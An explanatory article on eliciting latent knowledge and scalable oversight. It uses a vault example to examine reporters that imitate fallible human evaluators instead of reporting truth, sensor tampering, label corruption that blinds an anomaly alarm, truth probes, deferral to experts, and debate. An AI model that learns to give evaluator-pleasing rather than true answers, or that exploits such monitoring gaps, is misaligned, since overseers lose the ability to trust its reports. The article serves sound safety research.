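Wrong labels can disable ARC's proposed alarm too. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, a tampered scene scored 0 because tampering accounted for only 10 in 100,000 trusted scenes. Suppose the operators relabel flagged scenes and add those marked "yes" to the trusted set. Once they have added 91 tampered scenes, tampering accounts for more than 0.1% of the set. Every set of reasons that covers the required share must then include tampering, so a scene that tampering fully explains scores 1, the highest value. The labelers in the invented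 example gave about 1,500 wrong answers in each round, so a single round could be enough.

Operators can reduce this risk by adding a flagged scene to the trusted set only after confirming its label by some means other than watching the video. They can also keep the losing reporter running. The two reporters would then continue to disagree about replicas, so operators would still know which scenes to investigate, though not which reporter was right.

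## Repairing the mapping with labels from easier inputs

Operators may be able to repair the mapping by labeling simpler inputs instead of the flagged one. Suppose the alarm fires on a plan of several hundred commands that may take the diamond out through the ceiling. Nobody can judge that plan, but the operators can build scenes in which three commands open a ceiling hatch and anyone can see whether the diamond leaves. They label those scenes, retrain the reporter on them and rely on it to generalize to the original plan.

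Christiano and colleagues considered a strategy of this kind first. They thought it was plausible because translating what the predictor already represents may be the most natural way to answer questions about the vault. The new labels contain no information about the flagged plan, so they can only train the reporter to interpret the predictor's internal state. Any information about where the diamond went has to come from that state.

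### Labels that both reporters get right

On judgeable inputs, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same correct answers, at least where the predictor is right. Let $P(T)$ and $P(H)$ be the developers' probabilities, before they collect any labels, that training will produce the direct translator or the human simulator. Both reporters predict every label with certainty, so Bayes' rule gives

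$$\frac{P(T\mid\text{labels})}{P(H\mid\text{labels})}=\frac{P(T)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid T)}{P(\text{labels}\mid H)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(H)}.$$

Developers who think the human simulator is three times as likely before they collect a million easy labels should still think so afterward.

Examples of tampering don't change this if people can judge them. In the training set that Christiano and colleagues describe, the weak AI running the vault may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways extremely obvious to the evaluators. A person who sees the tampering answers "no", and so does the human simulator.

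Easy labels can still eliminate other faulty reporters. For example, the old reporter may have answered "yes" whenever the pedestal's alarm was silent, because no training scene had involved the ceiling. The hatch scenes would expose that mistake, and retraining might also correct the answer on the flagged plan. The strategy therefore suits a mapping that relied on a feature people can see is wrong, but it gives no assurance when the mapping fails in the same places as people do.

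*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in *truth probes*, simple classifiers that separate true from false using a language model's activations. If developers fit a probe only on cases where the model complies with its instructions, the data can't distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. Validation on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem, and the probe can later fail even though the truth is still recoverable from the activations. Finding out what a probe measures requires cases where the candidate answers differ, which in the vault are the cases people can't label.

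### What the impossibility theorem covers

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about this difficulty. They represent training as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes are facts about the world, the agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, but nobody records it, so the graph has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Sunshine is therefore *latent* for the developers, who can't reward an answer for being right about it. In the vault, the diamond's true location is latent for anyone who has only the video and the commands.

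The definition of honesty uses two such graphs, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the agent represents it. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess, so that for the answer $y$, every alternative $\hat y$ and the information $i$ the agent has,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y=y\mid i)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y=\hat y\mid i),$$

where the subscript marks the agent's own model. A soccer referee who repeats a mistaken offside call from a linesman he has good reason to trust is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesman took a bribe.

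Correct feedback can be enough to make honesty an agent's best strategy. If an agent's information determines the answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guesses are always true, so the truthful policies are exactly the honest ones. An agent that is sometimes wrong still does best by giving its best guess if an infallible check determines its reward. For example, a referee whose calls are all checked by a perfect video review has no reason to announce anything other than what he thinks happened.

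If fallible evaluators make *learnable* mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally learns to predict their verdict instead of reporting the truth. A mistake is learnable when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the fact. Suppose a labeler slips at random on 5% of scenes. The truth is still the best prediction of her label, so no other reporter scores better than the direct translator. But if she says "yes" to 90% of the replicas in the training set and the predictor represents them as replicas, a reporter that answers "yes" to all of them matches her 90% of the time and an honest one only 10%. This result assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, but the vault reporter's answers also help determine which plan the system carries out.

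The impossibility theorem concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Its proof compares two goals, giving the most probable true answer and giving the answer the evaluator would accept. The same policies are optimal for both goals throughout training. An agent with the second goal therefore performs perfectly in training but gives wrong answers as soon as it meets a situation where the evaluator is wrong. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce an agent with either goal.

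The theorem shows only that such a strategy may produce the simulator, and it gives no probability. Friedl and his co-authors define indifference by what the developers know. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favors some networks over others with the same loss, but a preference for the direct translator provides no assurance if the developers don't know about it. The theorem doesn't cover a strategy known to favor honest agents for some reason other than their behavior, for example because the developers can inspect how the reporter computes its answers. It also assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out open concepts and makes the problem easier than the real one.

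### A reporter that trains on its own answers

The debate about the mirrored dog also produced an argument against a stronger hope, that an algorithm could extend a concept beyond the easy cases with a guarantee of safety. Suppose people can recognize the cases in a set $E_0$ and answer a question correctly in all of them. The algorithm would use labels from $E_0$ to find a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and answers "yes" in at least one case outside $E_0$. The reporter could still answer "no" when the truth is "yes".

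That new "yes" must be correct, so the developers can add it to the training data as if a person had supplied it. The enlarged set $E_1$ meets the same conditions as $E_0$, and the algorithm can use it to find another reporter, which answers another new case. The developers keep all the reporters and answer "yes" if any of them does. As long as they can always find a predictor whose computation contains what the next reporter needs, the process can continue until it covers every case.

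A finite set of answers about easy scenes would then determine the right answer in every case, even where that answer depends on people's values. The proponents find this absurd and don't recommend the procedure. They think the absurdity suggests, but doesn't prove, that no algorithm can offer both guarantees from a narrow, finite dataset.

Some critics reply that retraining creates no evidence. Anything the labels and the predictor imply about a new case was already implied before the reporter labeled it, so an ideal reasoner would already have drawn the conclusion. The proponents agree that iteration can't beat ideal reasoning, but answer that the rounds might be the computational steps an ordinary learner needs to reach the same conclusion. They also suggest training new predictors on other sensors. A lidar scan would add evidence about the shape of the thing on the pedestal, but not about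 what the owner means by "the diamond", which the iteration is supposed to work out without new evidence.

Critics also point out that small errors accumulate. In one of their examples, a system has 20 on-off actuators and therefore about a million possible states, half of them safe. If each round adds one state and one added label in 1,024 is wrong, the finished set will contain about 500 wrong labels, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in $10^{222}$. This assumes that the error rate stays constant even though later reporters train on earlier mistakes. The proponents suggest answering "yes" only when several independently trained reporters agree. Two reporters with independent 1% error rates would both be wrong one time in 10,000, but if they share a blind spot, as reporters trained on the same people's labels may well do, they will still both be wrong one time in 100.

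The process may also stop early, or continue forever with little progress. Suppose the question is whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only simple essays shorter than 100,000 characters. A reporter could handle a longer essay that ends in blank spaces by deleting one space and trying again. Each round would solve a few new cases, but the process would never reach a long essay made of words. A guarantee of one new case per round is therefore too weak, and one of the proponents conceded that they might need to guarantee solving some percentage of the remaining cases. It is also not obvious that a useful predictor always exists, and this becomes less plausible the more cases the question is supposed to cover.

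Another objection again involves the two reporters. Two concepts may agree on every easy label but give opposite answers for some new case, and a reporter that must never be wrong has to answer "no" there. The proponents worry that this argument proves too much, since photographs of cats and dogs also always fit some other distinction, yet classifiers usually learn the intended one. But ordinary classifiers aren't guaranteed never to be wrong, and the iteration depends on that guarantee. A reporter that extends the concept less confidently the further it gets from the easy cases creates no paradox, but operators shouldn't treat its guesses as equal to human labels when adding them to the training set.

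### Probes trained on easy questions

Nothing guarantees that labels from easy inputs carry over to hard ones, so this has to be tested. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did so in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, the source of the Alice-and-Bob design in earlier sections. Using eight language models and 12 sets of questions, they fitted linear probes to the models' activations on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

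The best method compares the activations when the question is followed by "true" and when it is followed by "false". On Bob's hard questions it had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so labels from easy questions recovered about three-quarters of the difference. Without the jump in difficulty, the method recovered 89%. The share recovered varied by subject, from 92% on the sentiment of reviews to 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions.

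The training data for these probes was ambiguous in the same way as the reporter's. On Alice's questions, the right answer and the model's output are usually the same, so a probe could learn either. Probes on the network's middle layers tended to follow the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. This rule used no labels from hard questions or from Bob, and it favored probes that followed the right answer, which the labels alone couldn't do. Because that preference didn't come from fit to the data, their strategy was not indifferent in the theorem's sense.

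Adding hard questions to the training data made two of the methods perform worse. These methods look for a consistent true-or-false pattern and don't need labels for most of their training, so they could use the hard questions as well. Each recovered 54% of the difference when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but they recovered 15% and 36% when fitted to all the questions.

The experiment is still easier for the probes than the vault would be. Bob's rule gives wrong answers on easy questions too, so Alice's labels rule out a probe that always computes Bob's answer, but no label on an easy input rules out the human simulator. The models had also been trained on correct answers to Alice's questions, seemingly including the hard ones, which may have made the truth easier to extract than it would be from a model that nobody could train this way.

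### How far easy training carries

Later experiments on whole language models disagree about how well training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that easy training data worked almost as well on hard tests as hard training data did. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset, using a formula from educational testing in which a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

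$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

In one study, researchers sorted each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighboring levels and less as the gap grew. When the gap was large, the trained model could do worse than it had before training.

This suggests labeling the hardest scenes that people can still judge, rather than the easiest. But Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models, which in most of their datasets had little to do with difficulty for people. For example, school grade was a poor guide to which questions were hard for models. A vault scene just beyond what people can judge might be routine for the predictor, so the reporter would only have to generalize across a small gap in difficulty. The gap might also be large for a scene that people find easy. Operators who choose training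 scenes by how hard they seem to people could therefore misjudge how far the mapping has to generalize.

The form of a problem can matter more than its size. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems, and almost all the training methods improved results on larger ones. But the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. By analogy, practice with three-command thefts might help with a theft that takes three hundred similar commands, but not with one that the predictor represents in different terms.

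### Students that do better than their teachers

In all these experiments, the easy labels were correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced an experiment with fallible labels, in which a stronger model trains on labels from a weak model that stands in for human supervisors. In the vault, people would label the hard scenes as well and hope that the reporter turns out better than its labels. According to the summary of the findings in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the stronger model can often outperform the model that labeled its data.

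This seems compatible with the theorem about learnable mistakes, in which the best-performing agent copies its evaluator's errors, because the student probably isn't such an agent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theoretical work in which the effect occurs when the strong model can't fit the weak one's mistakes, and the improvement grows with the mismatch between the two models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training the student for too long, because it then overfits the teacher's labels. A human simulator is a reporter that has fitted the mistakes perfectly. The benefit therefore depends on those mistakes being hard to learn, and a more capable student may learn them.

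A small language model's errors may also be a poor stand-in for human ones. Human writing contains many examples of people making the same mistakes, so a large model trained on it could probably predict them well. A predictor trained only on camera footage would have had fewer examples to learn from, though it might still learn the pattern from the labels.

The improvement has other limits. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and when conditions change, confidently wrong labels can destabilize their training. That paper tries to learn which weak labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) skips labels that might do harm, and its approach outperformed methods that always use the weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the student several weak teachers. The student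 typically gave the most weight to the best one, without any information about their accuracy. But if every teacher mistakes a replica for the diamond, changing the weights won't produce a correct label.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training the model with a range of evaluators and telling it how good each one is. In deployment, the developers would ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. Cases where a careful evaluator corrects a hasty one would provide evidence that easy labels lack. But the ideal evaluator never appears in training, so a model that has learned what a very careful person would say fits all the data as well as one that has learned what is true.

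### What a test with known answers can show

Researchers can score these methods only on questions that somebody can answer. Mallen and colleagues point out that they couldn't run their experiment on questions that defeat human experts, because they would have had nothing to check the probes against. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) narrows its test further by asking the model each question five times in its normal role and discarding the question if the model's answer isn't true. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to see whether a detector can recover the truth when a model that can give the right answer plays a character who denies it. But it limits the test to facts that the researchers know and the model will normally state.

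A probe can do well on such facts without tracking truth itself. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of them and on question answering. It notes that the probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, since language models learn mostly by imitating what people write. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a probe that generalizes well may be responding to how coherent or likely a statement is.

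Tests with known answers can still rule out some reporters. For example, three reporters might fit the night guards' labels equally well: the direct translator, a simulator of the guards and a simulator of the vault's best engineers. Suppose the developers think each is equally likely, and they test the trained reporter on scenes that the engineers can judge and the guards can't. If it passes, it isn't simulating the guards, and the probability that it is the direct translator rises from one third to one half. More scenes labeled by the engineers can't raise that probability further, because both remaining candidates answer them correctly.

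If developers repeat this with many concepts and training almost never produces a simulator of the weaker labelers, they have indirect evidence that training favors the direct translator, even on scenes nobody can judge. This evidence is weaker than a label, since training might avoid simulating guards because they are erratic and still simulate engineers, who are correct much more often.

Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people, as long as its errors are independent of theirs. If a labeler and a reporter are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers, and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the reporter simulates the labeler perfectly, they always agree, so they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree.

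## Escalating flagged inputs to experts

A night guard who can't judge a flagged video may know someone who can, such as an engineer or a gemologist. An expert can help when the guard lacks expertise but not when the relevant fact is hidden, so operators need a rule for deciding which flagged inputs to refer.

### Comparing errors on the same input

Let $e_S(x)$ be the probability that the system's answer on input $x$ is wrong, $e_E(x)$ the probability that the expert's answer is wrong, and $k$ the cost of asking her, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. Referring the input pays when

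$$e_E(x)+k<e_S(x).$$

Without the cost $k$, this is essentially the standard rule in *learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning in which a system answers some inputs and passes the rest to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that the expert may know things the classifier doesn't. So she can do better than a classifier that makes perfect use of its own data.

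Both probabilities apply to a single input, and using averages over all inputs instead can reverse the decision. Suppose engineers are right about 95% of all plans and the mapping about 90%. The alarm flags a tenth of the plans, where the engineers are right 65% of the time and the mapping 70%. Sending 1,000 flagged plans to the engineers would then add 50 errors, even though the engineers are more accurate overall. They would help more on the other plans, where they are right 98% of the time and the mapping 92%.

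It is hard to estimate $e_S(x)$ on flagged inputs, because the system's stated confidence comes from the mapping that the alarm has put in doubt. Operators can check how often the mapping was right on earlier flagged inputs, but only where someone eventually determined the correct label.

### Mammograms that an AI refers to a radiologist

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested referral by giving an AI system two thresholds. The system cleared exams that scored below the lower threshold and referred those between the two thresholds to a radiologist. Exams above the upper threshold triggered a warning, which they called a safety net. The researchers measured *sensitivity*, the share of cancers found, and *specificity*, the share of normal exams correctly cleared.

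The AI alone was less accurate than a single radiologist on 82,851 exams from two screening sites that it had not trained on. Its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the radiologist. Together, they reached 89.8% sensitivity and 94.3% specificity, which were 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points (after rounding) above the radiologist alone, and the AI cleared 63% of exams without the radiologist.

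The results don't list the radiologists' accuracy on the referred exams alone, but it can be estimated from the totals. The researchers had set the upper threshold so that the safety net would wrongly flag about 2% of normal exams. If that rate held at the new sites, radiologists read the remaining 35% of normal exams and must have cleared about 89% of them to bring the combined specificity to 94.3%. They therefore raised false alarms on about 11% of the referred normal exams, compared with 6.6% of all normal exams, which suggests that the exams the AI referred were also harder for radiologists.

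Referral was still the right choice, because the AI did even worse on the same exams. Alone, the AI used a single threshold between the other two, so it gave the same verdicts on exams outside the referred group as it did in the combination. The whole difference between the combination and the AI alone therefore comes from the referred exams, where the radiologists' net gain was 5.2% of all cancers and 3.0% of all normal exams. By the same estimate, the AI alone would have cleared only about 81% of the referred normal exams.

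This study was a simulation on past readings and assumed that radiologists would accept every automatic verdict, including the wrong ones. Vara, the company behind the system, funded the study and employed some of its authors. The data also leave out cancers that both of the original readers missed, so the study can't show what happens when experts confidently make the same mistake.

### Mammograms that radiologists leave to an AI

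Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tried referral in the opposite direction, from radiologists to AI. They built an AI system from a collection of 130,838 mammograms, then had four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read half of 600 test cases, which included 120 cancers. When the radiologists were unsure, they could choose category 0 ("incomplete") or 3 ("probably benign") on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. In one arrangement, the AI then decided those cases. In another, the "union", the more serious of the radiologist's and the AI's verdicts counted.

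| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 54.8% or 67.3% | 83.6% or 87.3% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's assessment | 59.0% or 70.5% | 82.4% or 86.5% |
| Radiologist, with the AI deciding unsure cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Union of radiologist and AI | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The first two rows have two values each because the researchers treated unsure readings in two ways. The paper's abstract reports a rise in sensitivity to 83.9% and in specificity to 91.1%, but no single arrangement achieved both. The union found more cancers but also caused more false alarms, and it would have recalled about 26% of patients for further tests instead of 19%. Letting the AI decide only the unsure cases would have reduced recalls to 16%.

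The evidence for that last arrangement is strongest on false alarms. Its sensitivity was much higher than the unaided radiologists' by one count (70.5% against 54.8%), but 3.2 points higher by the other, a difference that could be due to chance. By the second count, simply showing radiologists the AI's assessment raised sensitivity just as much.

The referral condition depends on how accurate the AI was on the unsure cases, but the paper reports this inconsistently. Its text gives an AUROC of 88.14% for ambiguous cases, while its table gives the same number for the AI alone on all cases. The unsure cases were also relatively easy, because the reading test excluded many of the cases that had made senior radiologists hesitate, though those that remained could still puzzle a junior one. Ahmadinejad and her co-authors left out of the test any case that expert radiologists had originally put in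 category 3, and they left categories 0 and 3 out of the training data for the model that assessed risk.

### Learning whom to ask

A system can learn the referral rule from examples that contain the input, the true answer and the expert's answer. The standard method gives the classifier one extra output, meaning "ask the expert". Training raises this output on examples the expert got right. After training, the system refers an input whenever the extra output is at least as high as every class output.

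With several experts, the system can also learn whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used the human votes on CIFAR-10 images to simulate three experts, each knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. Experts chosen by the learned rule were right substantially more often than experts chosen at random. In the vault, such a rule might send questions about hatches to the engineer and questions about replicas to the gemologist. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists other research on experts who were absent from the training data, which would matter when a new expert joins the vault's staff.

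An expert's accuracy can change within a day. Mou and her co-authors cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system takes into account whether the expert's most recent checked answer was correct. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it consistently did better than one that ignored time.

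All these methods need true answers, and few are available for flagged inputs. If the vault's developers treat the engineers' consensus as the truth, the training data will show only how often each engineer agrees with the others. If they all make the same mistake, they will look perfectly accurate. Developers can test the engineers on staged thefts, but only on kinds of theft that somebody has thought of.

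Referral also determines what data the system collects on its own accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that passes some questions to experts, where only those questions receive a true answer. If the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop referring questions at that level and never detect that the model's answers there are often wrong. The paper's algorithm therefore treats the model as less accurate than the data suggest until it has collected enough expert answers. This is a reason to keep referring some inputs of a given kind even after the concept mapping seems to be repaired for that kind.

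### What a split vote contains

Asking more experts adds information when their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose five engineers are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If all five answer "yes", there is a 99.9% chance they are right. If they split three to two, there is an 80% chance the majority is right, the same as for a single engineer. Operators who store only the majority answer give both cases equal weight when they retrain the mapping.

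A second opinion is valuable in breast screening. Leibig and her co-authors report that a single radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers in their data on average, while two readers together found all of them by definition. If at least one reader marked each cancer as suspicious, the two must have disagreed on about a quarter of the cancers. A rule that recalled women only when both readers were suspicious would have missed that quarter. The German program instead sends disagreements to a consensus conference.

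That works because the patient either has cancer or doesn't. When a concept is open, a vote can hide the fact that no right answer exists yet. Suppose three biochemists examine the plan to mirror the dog. All three know that the mirrored dog couldn't digest its food. Two of them still call it healthy because every organ works, but the third disagrees. The majority label is "healthy", and a mapping retrained on it would favor an operation that all three know would starve the dog.

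Storing the share of votes is better, but the resulting label is ambiguous. "67% healthy" could describe a dog that two-thirds of experts would call healthy, or a dog with a two-in-three chance of surviving. The first case requires a decision about what "healthy" means, and the second requires more evidence. Operators can distinguish these cases by recording the facts each expert assumed, the meaning she gave the concept, and her answers to narrower questions, such as whether the dog will be able to eat. If experts agree on the facts but still give different labels, operators should record the disagreement as an open question and can add the narrower answers to the training set.

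The answer form can help show what the expert needs. BI-RADS has separate categories for "I need more images" and "probably benign, look again soon", which correspond roughly to a hidden fact and a late answer. The Iranian study combined them as "uncertain", which removed this information.

### A queue for one engineer

An expert who never makes a mistake may still answer too late. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to review a flagged plan, so she can handle six an hour. Normally three an hour arrive, evenly spaced, and she keeps up. Then something unusual happens throughout the building, and for one hour the alarm flags 30 plans. She reviews six and ends the hour with a backlog of 24. Once arrivals return to normal, the backlog shrinks by three an hour, so she needs another eight hours to clear it.

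If she has to start on each plan within half an hour and takes them in order of arrival, she gets to only about the first four plans of the surge in time. The other 26 are late, and so are 21 ordinary plans that arrive over the next seven hours. If she takes the newest plan first, only 23 plans are late, and she can still label those afterward for retraining. Five engineers could have handled the surge without any backlog, but on a normal day they would be idle 90% of the time.

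Saketos and colleagues include the queue in the referral rule. In their model, the system refers a question when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting that the referral causes, both now and later. Their experts are always right, so $e_E(x)$ is zero. As an invented example, let a wrong answer cost 100, a review 5 and each hour of delay 12, and ignore any effect on later plans. With no queue, the engineer answers in ten minutes, and the system should refer the plan if the mapping is more than 7% likely to be wrong. With 24 plans ahead of this one, her answer takes more than four hours to arrive, and the threshold rises to 55%.

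So a long queue makes the system accept answers it would otherwise have referred to experts. That may be reasonable for a customer service chatbot, but in the vault a wrong "yes" could lose the diamond. If the loss from such an error is set at 10,000 instead of 100, referral is still worthwhile at 0.55%, even with 24 plans waiting. The operators would then need a safe way to hold those plans back until experts can review them.

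### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo runs driverless taxis there and designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

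In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals had failed by noon and that its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all of these involved dark signals. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services.

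A licensed driver with a clear view can easily judge whether a car may cross an intersection with dark signals, and Waymo's agents usually answer promptly. They could judge these inputs on an ordinary day, but not when so many arrived at once. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. At that staffing level, one simultaneous request from each of the 829 cars would have given every agent about 12 to answer. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

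The requests also depended on one another. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. A queue that treats every request as separate can't account for this.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking a region gives the cars information about the outage that each of them lacked, and one entry by an operator can replace many individual confirmations. This is close to a repair, but Waymo describes the benefit as fewer requests, which alone doesn't show that the cars now cross dark intersections correctly.

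A prompt answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash. When a wrong "no" is far more dangerous than a wrong "yes", as it is here, the company could require a second agent to agree before the car moves. As with the union rule for mammograms, this would cause more false alarms, and each question would occupy two agents.

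## AI critique and debate as help for the labeler

An engineer or a gemologist may not have time to help, but an AI model can read several hundred actuator commands in seconds, and operators can run as many copies as the queue requires. If the model labeled the flagged plan itself, nobody would have checked the label. *Critique* and *debate* leave the decision with the labeler. In critique, a model points out flaws in a proposed answer. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the labeler judges. Both are methods for *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at a task.

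### Recognizing a fact instead of finding it

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) illustrates this with logical formulas. It can take an extremely long time to find out whether any combination of true and false values makes a large formula true. But if an AI system supplies such a combination, a person can check it by plugging in the values.

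Similarly, a labeler may never notice the one command in several hundred that opens a hatch, but understand it at once when somebody points to it. Suppose a flagged plan removes the diamond and something in her evidence gives this away. Let $f$ be the probability that she notices it alone, $s$ the probability that the model points it out, and $r$ the probability that she then recognizes what it means. She labels the plan correctly with probability

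$$f+(1-f)\,s\,r.$$

With invented values of 5%, 80% and 90%, the model's help raises the share of thefts she catches from 5% to 73%.

The model will also raise false objections to safe plans. If it does so for half of them and she accepts one false objection in five, she wrongly rejects 10% of safe plans. If she accepted every objection, she would catch 81% of thefts but reject half of the safe plans, and her labels would add almost nothing to the model's objections. The method therefore depends on her ability to tell true objections from false ones.

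### One flagged plan, criticized and debated

Suppose the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal throughout, but command 141 of 300 opens a hatch in the ceiling, and a mechanical arm swaps the diamond for a replica while a spotlight dazzles the camera. The labeler has the video, the commands and the building's manual. Working alone, she watches the video, skims the commands and answers "yes".

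To get a critique, the operators give a model the same evidence the labeler has, along with her answer, and ask what is wrong with the answer. The model writes that command 141 releases the hatch above the pedestal and that the picture goes white for half a second soon afterward. She looks up the command in the manual, replays the half second and changes her label to "no". She needed the model to find where to look, but she didn't have to trust it, because she would also have found out from the manual if it had misread the command.

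A critique presents only one side, though, so the labeler might not think of a harmless explanation, such as that the hatch might be opening to let a cleaning arm through. In a debate, one model has to defend "yes", so it offers this explanation. Its opponent replies that a later command closes the arm's gripper at exactly the height of the diamond. The dispute is now about what a single command does, which she can look up.

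Neither method works as well if the theft leaves no trace that the labeler can check. For example, the arm's behavior might depend on a quirk of its electronics that no manual describes. A critic can still write that the diamond is gone, and it may be right, but she has to decide whether to believe it without being able to verify it.

### Critics of summaries and code

Early experiments tested whether critiques help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers who saw a model's critiques reported more flaws in written answers than unassisted labelers did. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more serious ones, and they took only slightly longer. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They also rated the answers lower. Reporting more flaws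 doesn't necessarily make a verdict more accurate, though. The model was also trained on data from the same pool of labelers, so its critiques may mostly have reminded them to be as careful as they already knew how to be.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to criticize code written by other models (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also invented bugs, which could cause reviewers to make mistakes. Teams of a person and a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, so the person helped mainly by filtering out false objections.

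The critics found hundreds of mistakes in training data that people had rated "flawless". These raters had seen no reason to ask for help, so a procedure that relies on labelers to express doubt would have missed the mistakes. Operators can instead have a critic examine every label before it enters the training set.

Even an unreliable helper can be useful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done without its help.

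### Hidden texts and visible problems

Most early debate experiments used questions about a long text that only the debaters could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate gave judges more accurate answers than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive increased the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks with no hidden text, where debate didn't consistently help more than letting the judge answer directly.

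Debate's success when the judge can't see the text is weak evidence that it would help with flagged inputs. Such a judge may need only the right quotation, such as a sentence saying that the butler was in London, which she can understand as well as the debater does. The labeler of a flagged input often has all of it in front of her already, say 300 commands, and needs to understand what the commands do together.

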